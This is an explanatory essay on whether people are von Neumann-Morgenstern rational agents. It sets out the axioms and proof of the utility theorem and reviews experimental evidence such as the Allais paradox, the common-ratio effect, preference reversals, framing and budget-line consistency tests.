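# Are people VNM-rational agents? Inconsistent choice, misreported motives and idealised agent models

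## What does it take to be a VNM-rational agent?

The von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility theorem is a result in decision theory about choosing between options with uncertain results. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set it out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, the VNM axioms, then each possible outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by probability). A VNM-rational agent is one whose preferences satisfy all four axioms. Much of modern economics relies on this model, but whether actual people fit it is an empirical question.

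The idea of valuing gambles by an average is much older than the theorem. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces it to letters between Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat about how to split the stakes of an unfinished game. Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. One problem with his rule is the St Petersburg lottery, which pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds 50 cents to the average, so the average is infinite, yet most people would pay only a modest sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should instead average the satisfaction they get from money, which grows more slowly than the money does.

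Early in the twentieth century, a group of economists called the ordinalists argued that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences, not units of satisfaction, as Wolfgang Schwarz recounts in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. If you pick tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit your choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why averages of such numbers are meaningless. A coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 average of a toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now ranks higher. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Frank Ramsey before them in 1926, got round the problem by looking at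 how people choose between gambles.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a known probability. The lottery {p A, (1−p) B} yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Outcomes need not be money, and they can themselves be lotteries. A sure thing is also a lottery, with a single outcome of probability 1. L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M that she strictly prefers L, and L ~ M that she is indifferent.

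To satisfy completeness, an agent must have some ranking of any two lotteries, even if it is a tie:

For all L and M: L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both).

To be VNM-rational, someone with job offers in Leeds and Lisbon must either prefer one or be indifferent between them. She can't have no view on how they compare. This requirement seems harmless when the options are similar, such as two investment portfolios. Steele and Stefánsson are less sure about it when the options differ in kind, such as making two more people literate and helping two more people reach the age of sixty.

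Transitivity concerns three options at a time:

If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.

A diner who prefers Thai food to pizza and pizza to burgers should prefer Thai food to burgers. If she prefers burgers to Thai food, her preferences are circular, and a trader could in principle charge her for each swap around the circle (a money pump).

Continuity is the least familiar of the axioms:

If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then for some probability p: M ~ {p L, (1−p) N}.

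A VNM-rational agent finds any middling outcome exactly as good as some gamble between a better and a worse one. Suppose the better outcome is a gain of $10, the middling one is the status quo and the worse one is death. Many people would say that no odds could make them gamble their life for $10. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, even though crossing a street carries a very small chance of death.

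The last axiom, independence, does most of the work in the theorem and causes most of the controversy:

For any N and any p > 0, L ≽ M if and only if {p L, (1−p) N} ≽ {p M, (1−p) N}.

Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, but the office drinks machine pours plain water three times in ten, whichever button you press. You should still press the button for tea. Hardly anyone would object to this in the abstract, but many people violate the axiom in a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox.

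The agent must also care only about the final odds, however many stages the lottery has. For example, having to win two coin tosses in a row for a prize must be as good as a single one-in-four chance of it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a fifth axiom, Reduction, while Steele and Stefánsson treat it as a technical assumption about lotteries. The difference doesn't affect anything below.

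### The theorem and its proof

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ), and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that L gives to the outcomes x₁ to xₙ.

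The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's preferences. Because these are complete and transitive, they rank all the outcomes from worst to best. The worst outcome, w, gets utility 0 and the best, b, gets utility 1. (If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, any constant function will do.) For any outcome x in between, continuity guarantees a probability q at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for sure and the lottery {q b, (1−q) w}. Only one value of q works, because independence implies that a higher chance of b always makes the lottery better. The utility u(x) is this q, the lowest chance of getting b rather than w that the agent would accept in exchange for x.

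We still have to show that the agent ranks lotteries by the average of these numbers. Suppose we replace each outcome xᵢ of a lottery L with its matching gamble between b and w. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each swap. The resulting multi-stage lottery can only end in b or w, and its overall chance of b is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the expected utility of L. If we do the same to a second lottery M, the agent is comparing two lotteries over the same two prizes. It prefers the one with the higher chance of b, so it prefers whichever of L and M has the higher expected utility.

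The converse is easier to prove. Anyone who ranks lotteries by a probability-weighted average of fixed numbers satisfies the axioms. Independence holds, for instance, because mixing the same lottery N into both options adds (1−p)EU(N) to both sides of the comparison, which cancels out.

### A worked example

Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether he finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer him a choice between Bangkok for sure and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until he is indifferent between the two options. If he is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

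We can use this number to predict a choice he has not yet faced. He is offered either a raffle with a 70% chance of Bangkok and a 30% chance of Amsterdam, or a fair coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The raffle's expected utility is 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 and the coin toss's is 0.5, so a VNM-rational traveller will take the raffle. If he takes the coin toss, either he has violated an axiom, his preferences have changed, or the figure of 3/4 was wrong.

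The method also works for outcomes outside the original range. Suppose he likes a fourth holiday, Dubrovnik, better than Cardiff, and is indifferent between Cardiff for sure and an even chance of Dubrovnik or Amsterdam. Then half of u(Dubrovnik) must equal 1, so u(Dubrovnik) is 2.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have been 4, and every prediction would have been the same. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences then so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, and no other functions do. Temperature scales work the same way. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to call one day "twice as warm" as another. Comparisons of differences don't depend on the scale, so Bangkok's utility is always three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

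For the same reason, one cannot compare utilities between people. Two travellers might both have an indifference point of 3/4, even if one would be delighted to visit Cardiff and the other would merely tolerate it. Their preferences over lotteries are identical, so those preferences cannot be used to judge whose holiday matters more.

### Risk aversion over money

A VNM-rational agent need not take every bet with a favourable average payout, though people often suppose she must. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz considers a lottery with a 20% chance of £1,000 and an 80% chance of nothing. Its average payout is £200, yet a cautious person might prefer £100 for sure. Suppose her utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000. The lottery then has an expected utility of 0.8, which is less than 1, so taking the £100 maximises her expected utility. With the utility of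 nothing set at 0, she will prefer the sure £100 whenever £1,000 has less than five times the utility of £100, which happens if the value of an extra pound falls fast enough as the sum grows.

Bernoulli himself proposed that utility is the logarithm of a person's total wealth. If someone with this utility function is equally likely to end up with a total of $50 or $150, her expected wealth is $100. But her expected utility is the logarithm of about $86.60, so she would exchange the gamble for any guaranteed total above that amount.

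Schwarz admits that there is something odd about this treatment of risk. That money matters less to the rich than to the poor seems to have nothing to do with risk as such. A person might value every pound as much as the last and still dislike gambling, because she likes to know what she will get. The axioms allow for caution that comes from the diminishing value of money, but no utility function can capture her attitude unless the descriptions of the outcomes somehow include her taste for certainty as well as sums of money.

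### What the theorem does not claim

An agent can be VNM-rational without calculating anything. The theorem establishes that a utility function exists, but the agent need not know or consult it. Buchak considers this part of the theorem's appeal. People may be unable to find precise utilities by introspection, but someone who knows their preferences between pairs of lotteries can work the utilities out.

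A VNM-rational agent need not be selfish. Outcomes can include strangers' health or whether a promise is kept, and a person who would give up her savings to protect either may satisfy every axiom. Steele and Stefánsson attribute the common belief that such agents must be selfish to the selfish preferences that economists tend to write into their models. VNM utility is also distinct from happiness. Until the early twentieth century, many writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure and the absence of pain, whereas VNM utility is whatever number fits the agent's preferences.

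The axioms also put no limit on how bad an agent's goals may be. Buchak connects decision theory with David Hume's view that reason cannot condemn a desire, even that of preferring the world's destruction to a scratched finger. A sadist with consistent preferences is VNM-rational, and so is a person with a consistent passion for counting blades of grass.

The theorem does not by itself show that anyone ought to maximise expected utility. Schwarz lays out the argument for that conclusion, which adds two premises to the theorem. The first is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. The theorem then supplies a function whose expected value such an agent maximises. The second premise is that this function is the agent's true utility function. Both premises are needed to conclude that a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The theorem is beyond dispute, but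 the premises are philosophical claims that people can and do reject.

### Describing, prescribing and representing

Whether a violation of the axioms matters depends on what someone uses the model for. A psychologist or an economist may use it as a hypothesis about what people will choose. If people reliably choose otherwise, the hypothesis is false, and Buchak reports that researchers with this aim have largely dropped it in favour of other models.

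Philosophers more often use the model to prescribe. On this use the axioms are standards for preferences, somewhat as the rules of logic are standards for beliefs, and a person who breaks them has made a mistake. Evidence that most people break them does not refute the standard, any more than bad arithmetic refutes arithmetic. (It might still prompt doubts about the standard, if the people in question stand by their choices after careful thought.)

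One can also use the model merely to represent preferences, as a compact way of writing down an ordering. Buchak calls this view formalism. On this view, "utility" doesn't refer to anything in a person's head, and to say that she has a utility function is only to say that her preferences satisfy the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), many mid-twentieth-century decision theorists held this view, as do many economists today. Their opponents hold that utility measures something psychologically real, such as strength of desire.

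Arguments about whether people "have utility functions" often mix these uses, as does some respectable work. Buchak describes an interpretive project in which philosophers infer people's beliefs and desires from their behaviour by assuming that people roughly maximise expected utility. A man might generally take an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but once leave it at home under a black sky. He presumably dislikes getting wet much more than carrying an umbrella, and was careless that day. The interpreter finds the set of consistent preferences closest to the man's actual ones and attributes those to him. This description involves a good deal of prescription, because the interpreter has to decide which of the man's choices were mistakes.

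### Why any behaviour fits some utility function

Anyone can be described as a utility maximiser if an "outcome" is a complete history, including everything the agent sees and does. The utility function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent acts exactly as they in fact would, and 0 to all the others. Whatever the agent does then has the highest possible utility, even throwing away their wages. This function is useless because we would have to know all of the agent's behaviour before we could write it down.

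A milder version of the same trick is harder to dismiss. Buchak takes the case of Maurice from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would choose sightseeing in Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering over staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly. If there are only three outcomes, his preferences form a circle and no three numbers can represent them, because Rome would have to score higher than mountaineering, home higher than Rome, and mountaineering higher than home. But Maurice's reasons make sense. To him, staying at home after turning down mountaineering differs from staying at home after turning down Rome. If these count as two separate outcomes, his preferences no longer form a circle.

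Once the outcomes are split this way, completeness requires Maurice to have a preference between "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains", a choice that nobody could ever offer him. If the theorist can fill in such preferences at will and split outcomes as finely as she likes, no two of Maurice's actual choices ever involve the same outcome, so no set of choices can be inconsistent. One choice also gives no basis for predicting the next. The holiday example above led to a prediction only because "Bangkok" was the same prize in the raffle as in the first question.

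Philosophers have suggested several limits on splitting. John Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier requires that the agent actually prefers one, and Philip Pettit requires that they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Broome's rule needs a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, which the axioms do not provide. The other two require knowledge of the agent's mind that an observer may not have. Some theorists instead accept that everyone fits the model and treat it as a framework for organising a person's desires. This position is coherent, but those who take it can no longer cite a good fit as evidence that people are rational. The answer to "are people VNM-rational?" can turn out to be no only if someone fixes the list of outcomes before looking at the choices.

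### Preferences, reports and motives

The word "preference" has so far covered three things that can differ. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's choices. A stated preference is what the person reports. A motive is a consideration that caused the choice, whether or not the person reports it. Suppose a woman gives £1,000 to a hospital when she could have given it to a library. Her revealed preference is for the hospital. If asked, she may say that she prefers the hospital, or that she values both equally. Her motive might be concern for the patients or a wish to have her name on a plaque in the lobby.

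The mathematics works for any relation ≽ that satisfies the axioms, whatever the relation stands for. Economists in the revealed preference tradition, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938, take it to stand for choice or dispositions to choose. Completeness then holds automatically, as Steele and Stefánsson observe, provided that a person who faces two options must take one. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. Completeness is then a substantive requirement, since people may have reached no such judgement.

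Schwarz gives several reasons for distinguishing choice from preference. A person who is indifferent still has to pick something, so her choice looks like a strict preference. A person may also be wrong about the options. If you take the apple because you think the banana is made of wax, your choice doesn't show that you prefer apples to bananas. Finally, the offer itself can change your beliefs. To measure how much you value peace in Syria against being able to play the piano, an experimenter might offer you a lottery between the two, but if you believed the offer, you would have learned something very strange about the world, and your other beliefs would shift accordingly.

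The VNM axioms constrain an agent's preferences, not her motives or reports. A habitual liar is VNM-rational if her preferences satisfy the axioms, and honesty does not make circular preferences VNM-rational. Expected utility theory also cannot describe why an agent has the preferences she does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a richer framework that can, in which preferences depend on the properties that the agent perceives in each option. In the standard theory, the same utility function represents two donors who rank every available gift in the same order, even if one gives for the sake of the patients and the other for the plaque. The difference shows up only if someone offers a gift without a plaque and the analyst has listed "with plaque" and "without plaque" as separate outcomes.

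Reports do matter in practice, because asking people is often the easiest way to find out what they prefer. The traveller might have told the experimenter that his indifference point was 3/4, perhaps to please a companion who loves Bangkok, when it was really 1/2. The 70% chance of Bangkok would then be worth 0.35 to him and the coin toss for Cardiff 0.5, so he would take the coin toss, contrary to the prediction. An experimenter who trusted his answer would conclude that he was inconsistent, even though his preferences may satisfy every axiom.

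## How far do people's choices depart from the axioms?

In nearly all the experiments below, the outcomes are sums of money that the experimenter fixed in advance, so a person's choices can contradict the model. Researchers have tested independence more than any other axiom, largely because the French economist Maurice Allais attacked it in 1953 with two examples.

### The Allais paradox

Allais's first example is a pair of choices with prizes in francs. It is easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

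| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Option B | nothing | 500 million | 100 million |
| Option C | 100 million | 100 million | nothing |
| Option D | nothing | 500 million | nothing |

The first choice is between A, which pays 100 million for certain, and B, which has a 1% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays 100 million or more. The second is between C, an 11% chance of 100 million, and D, a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people pick A and then D.

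No utility function allows both. Write u(100) for the utility of 100 million francs, and so on. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

Taking 0.89u(100) from each side leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and taking 0.89u(0) from each side leaves

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100),

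which is the first inequality turned round. The contradiction doesn't depend on how much the person likes money or how cautious she is, since the derivation puts no limits on the three utilities.

The relevant axiom is independence. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person picks, so under independence they should make no difference. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. A VNM-rational agent can therefore pick either A and C, or B and D. Picking A and D violates independence, and experimenters call this combination the Allais paradox. Picking B and C also violates it, and they call this the reverse paradox.

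### The common-ratio problem

Allais's second example has a simpler structure. *Prospect Theory* (1979), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, gives a well-known version. The first choice is between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. The second is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. These are the same two options with the probabilities of winning divided by four.

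Set the utility of nothing at 0. Anyone who takes the sure $3,000 must have

u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000).

Anyone who then goes for the 20% chance of $4,000 must have

0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000).

Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first line. Independence fails again, because each option in the second choice gives a one-in-four chance of playing the matching option in the first and otherwise pays nothing.

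When Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people these questions, with imaginary prizes, 80% took the sure sum and 65% took the 20% chance, so at least 45% must have made both choices.

### How robust are the two patterns?

For decades both effects had a reputation as dependable findings. The economists Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, checked this by pooling data from 81 experiments in 29 studies. They did the same for the second effect, with 143 experimental designs and 14,909 observations, in a companion paper (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*), which also gives the tally for both:

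| | Designs | Effect present | No effect | Effect reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais paradox | 81 | 46.9% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Common-ratio effect | 143 | 59.4% | 30.1% | 10.5% |

These are percentages of designs, not people. A design counts as showing the Allais paradox if significantly more people choose A and D than choose B and C. "No effect" means that the two kinds of violation roughly balance, though both may still be common. An earlier version of the Allais paper, in which Blavatskyy and colleagues covered 83 experiments, gives the results of each. In one small experiment, 30% of participants broke the axiom in one direction and 30% in the other, which counts as no paradox. In another, 95% of participants obeyed the axiom, but the design counts as showing the paradox because the violators all broke it in the same direction.

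Which of the two patterns is more common depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the questions. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the classic Allais pattern most often with large imaginary prizes. The pattern was also more common when the middle prize was close to the top one, as in a version by Kahneman and Tversky with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds.

The paradox also depends on how the riskier option divides the probability it takes from the middle prize. To get from A to B, Allais took 11 percentage points from the 100 million and gave 10 to the top prize and only 1 to "nothing". In experiments that divide the points equally, the paradox tends to reverse. Chris Starmer (1992), for example, used small real prizes and gave 10 points to the top prize and 10 to "nothing". Of his 124 participants, 27% made the reverse pair of choices and only 9% made the classic one.

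The format of the question also affects people's choices. John Conlisk (1989) gave 236 people the original Allais questions with large imaginary prizes, and half of them violated expected utility theory. He gave another 212 people the same prizes and final odds laid out in three steps, and only 28% did. A VNM-rational agent cares only about the final odds of each prize, so someone whose choices change with the format departs from the model, even if her choices in the stepwise format fit the theory.

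The common-ratio effect responds to much the same features. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that presenting the options as plain probabilities, rather than in stages or as frequencies, makes the inconsistent pair of choices about 21 percentage points more likely. The size of the ratio was the strongest influence. Kahneman and Tversky multiplied the chances of winning by 1/4, while Allais multiplied them by 1/100. In Allais's version, a sure 100 million became a 1% chance of 100 million, and a 98% chance of 500 million became a 0.98% chance. Going from 1/4 to 1/100 adds about 13 points. The inconsistent pair is also more common when the prizes are close together, and in an earlier experiment Blavatskyy reversed the effect by widening the gap between the middle and top prizes.

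Both effects are more common when prizes are large but hypothetical, but the evidence on real prizes is mixed. As real stakes rise, the Allais pattern becomes more common in one analysis, while the common-ratio pattern becomes less common in the other. The median real prize in the common-ratio data was only $34 (in 2010 dollars), so neither estimate is much of a guide to choices about houses or pensions.

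The tallies partly reflect which prizes and odds experimenters chose. Blavatskyy and colleagues point out that the results would have looked different if most experimenters had chosen others. That counts against treating either effect as a constant of human nature, but it does little to defend the axiom. Independence applies to every set of prizes and odds, so a person who breaks it only in some designs still breaks it. A large reversed effect, with most violators choosing B and C, is as much of a problem for expected utility theory as the original effect.

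### Transitivity

Transitivity is hard to test because people do not always choose the same way when offered the same options twice. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky used five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each one after it offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He drew the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last.

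Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose in cycles. Each then faced every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight showed the pattern he expected: they usually chose the first gamble over the second, the second over the third and so on, but the last over the first. This is good evidence that an experimenter can deliberately produce such cycles, but poor evidence of how common they are, given how Tversky picked the gambles and the people.

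Random errors can also make choices form a cycle. Suppose Ann ranks A above B and B above C, but has a 10% chance of picking the wrong option from each pair. Her three choices form a cycle if she errs only on A against C, or if she errs on both other pairs but not that one. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. For someone who tosses a coin each time, it is 25%. So we can learn very little about Ann's preferences from a single cycle.

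Asking many times, as Tversky did, reduces this problem but creates another. Suppose Ben's tastes vary, and a third of the time he ranks the options A, B, C, a third of the time B, C, A, and a third of the time C, A, B. His ranking is transitive at any given moment. But over many trials he will choose A over B, B over C and C over A about 67% of the time each, because each of these preferences holds in two of the three rankings. Anyone looking at the majorities would conclude that his preferences are circular.

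Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), proposed a test that allows for people like Ben. Any transitive ranking can include at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if a person always chooses according to some transitive ranking, even one that keeps changing, the rates at which they make these three choices can add up to at most 2. Ben's add up to exactly 2. Someone who made each choice 80% of the time would have a total of 2.4, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce. Regenwetter and his co-authors re-examined Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the supposed cases of intransitivity were compatible with transitive rankings that vary.

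Their test is lenient, since a person who tosses a coin for every choice has a total of 1.5 and passes easily. Ben may be transitive at every moment, but no single utility function predicts what he does over a week, so he is not a VNM-rational agent with fixed preferences. The re-analysis weakens the case that people have stable circular preferences, but it does not establish whether they have stable preferences at all.

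### Choosing and pricing

A different kind of inconsistency appears when people both choose between two gambles and put a price on each. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered it in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), using pairs of gambles with similar average payouts. In one typical pair, the safer bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, an average payout of $3.86. The long shot has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50, an average payout of $3.85.

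Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone would sell the safer bet for no less than $4 and the long shot for no less than $7. If they are truly indifferent between each bet and its price, transitivity requires them to prefer the long shot, because they prefer $7 to $4. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

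The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that the effect would survive proper experimental controls. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed ways to explain it away, including a lack of real incentives, and designed experiments to test them. With no money at stake, people who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot a little over half the time. With real money at stake, they did so about 70% of the time. The opposite reversal was much rarer, occurring in little more than a tenth of the cases where people had chosen the long shot. Random slips should produce both kinds at more similar rates, so this asymmetry is stronger evidence for the effect than the total number of reversals.

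Preference reversals are a problem for measuring utilities. With bets like these, the method that worked for the traveller's holidays would often predict the wrong choice.

### Framing

The axioms apply to lotteries themselves, so they assume that the wording of a choice makes no difference. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) tested this with a story about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of about 150 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group of about the same size chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain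 option.

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so both groups faced the same pair of lotteries. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment can't show that any particular student contradicted herself. But 72% and 22% are 50 points apart, so if the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have answered differently had they read the other version. A person whose preference between two lotteries depends on the wording has no single relation ≽ that could satisfy or violate the four axioms.

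### Completeness and continuity

Researchers have paid less attention to the remaining two axioms, with good reason. No finite set of choices can refute continuity, because a person who refuses a risk, however small, might still accept a smaller one.

Completeness is difficult to test because most experiments make people choose. Someone who can't rank two options might pick a different one each time, so incomplete preferences look like inconsistent ones. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs many choices from the same person over overlapping options.

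### Consistency across many choices

Budget-line experiments measure how far people's choices depart from the axioms. The participant sees a line on a screen showing all the ways she can divide her money between two accounts, x and y, and clicks on the division she wants. A random draw then gives each account an equal chance of being the one that pays out. The prices of the accounts change from round to round.

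For example, suppose she has 100 to spend, and a point in x costs 1 while a point in y costs 2. She buys 20 points in x and 40 in y. In the next round the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 in x and 20 in y. In the first round she could have had the second bundle for 80, so she seems to prefer the first bundle. But in the second round she could have had the first bundle for 80, so she seems to prefer the second. No utility function fits both choices, as long as more points are better. Longer chains of choices can produce contradictions in the same way. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a person's choices contain no such contradictions, some utility function fits them all.

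Almost everyone is occasionally inconsistent, so researchers usually report how inconsistent a person is, using a score called the critical cost-efficiency index. To calculate it, they shrink all her budgets by the same proportion, just far enough to remove every contradiction between her choices. The score is the fraction of the budgets that remains. In the example, if both budgets shrink from 100 to 80, each bundle is only just affordable at the other's prices, and the contradiction goes away. Her score is 0.8, so she may be wasting up to 20% of her money. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

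The best-known study of this kind, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), tested 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands, rather than the usual student volunteers. Each person was given 25 budget lines, with one round paid in real money. The 2013 working paper reports an average score of 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. In an earlier laboratory study, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced a harder test of 50 lines each.

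A high score shows only that some utility function fits the choices, and that function may be a strange one. Someone who puts everything into account x in every round scores a perfect 1, because she is maximising the number of points in x. But in many rounds x is the more expensive account, and she could have bought more points in y with the same chance of being paid. Such a choice is *dominated*, meaning that another available lottery gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum and a better chance of reaching some. Choi and colleagues computed a second score that also penalises dominated choices, which lowered the Dutch average from 0.881 to 0.733.

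Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, extended the method to test all the axioms behind expected utility together. They gave roughly 170 people at two Californian universities 50 rounds each, with three accounts in place of two. For each person they computed one score for fitting any utility function, a second for fitting one that never favours a dominated lottery, and a third for fitting expected utility. Each condition is stricter than the last, so the scores can only go down:

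| What the choices must fit | Perfect score | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Any utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| A utility function that respects dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

At the 0.95 threshold, 72% of the participants failed at the second step, and only another 12% failed because of the extra demands of expected utility. For 85% of participants, the drop from a perfect score to the second score was larger than the drop from the second to the third. Dembo and colleagues conclude that economists have been relaxing the wrong axiom. Most rivals to expected utility theory give up independence but keep completeness, transitivity and respect for dominance, and most of the participants' departures from expected utility came from violating these conditions.

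The third account also allowed a new test of transitivity. A person could now prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without any two choices contradicting each other directly, which would point to complete but intransitive preferences. This is impossible with only two accounts, where any circle of choices contains a direct contradiction, as in the example above. But every participant whose choices formed a longer circle also contradicted themselves directly somewhere, which fits badly with theories on which people have complete but intransitive preferences.

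The conclusion about independence needs two qualifications. All the accounts were equally likely to pay, so participants never faced the small changes in probability, such as a 1% chance of getting nothing, that the Allais questions rely on. Dembo and colleagues also treat respect for dominance as a separate axiom, whereas in the VNM framework it follows from independence if the agent prefers more money to less. A person who buys a dominated lottery therefore violates the VNM axioms too. The experiment changes which axioms the participants are said to violate, but they are still no closer to being VNM-rational.

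### How often, how large and for whom

Exact conformity is very rare once people have made a few dozen choices. With only two choices, the rate of violation depends on the questions. In the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, the share of people whose answers to the Allais questions broke expected utility theory ranged from 5% to 74%. (Half of those answering at random would do so.) Some of the best evidence within this range comes from Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), who put the same questions to a representative Dutch sample and to students in a laboratory:

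| Prizes | Dutch public | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Millions, imaginary | 49% of 401 | 36% of 70 |
| Small, imaginary | 21% of 501 | 5% of 79 |
| Small, real | 26% of 524 | 8% of 74 |

With small prizes, expected utility theory described the choices of at least nine in ten students and about three quarters of the public. When the prizes were hypothetical millions, it failed to describe the choices of half the public. John List and Michael Haigh (2005) found that professional traders violated the theory less often than students (30% against 53%), though they tested only 54 traders and 30 students. Across all the experiments, being a student had no clear effect on the rate of either kind of violation, so the gap between students and the public in Huck and Müller's data may not be general.

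The budget-line scores differ between groups too, but only modestly. In the Dutch panel, Choi and colleagues found that older people wasted about 5 percentage points more of their budgets than younger people, and people on low incomes wasted about 3 points more than people on high incomes. The gaps between less and more educated people and between women and men were each about 2.5 points. Scores also varied widely within every group.

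These scores seem to be related to outcomes outside the laboratory. Among households similar in income, education, age and family structure, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. The main estimate comes from 517 households and has a wide margin of error. Adding further controls, such as past income, hardly changed it. But this is a correlation, and an unmeasured trait such as patience or care with detail could explain both the higher scores and the greater wealth.

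Measures of rationality are riskier to use for rating individuals than for comparing groups. Nitsch et al. (2022) studied their reliability and described the results as a "sobering picture" of the prospects for measuring rationality with present methods. Someone with a single low score may have chosen inconsistently on that occasion without being inconsistent in general.

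## Are the departures noise, mistakes or considered preferences?

A person can break the axioms without having unusual preferences. She may know what she prefers but choose the wrong option by mistake, or she may find the options too hard to evaluate. She may also understand the options and want something that expected utility theory leaves out. Much of the debate over these explanations concerns the common-ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

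### How random error can imitate the common-ratio effect

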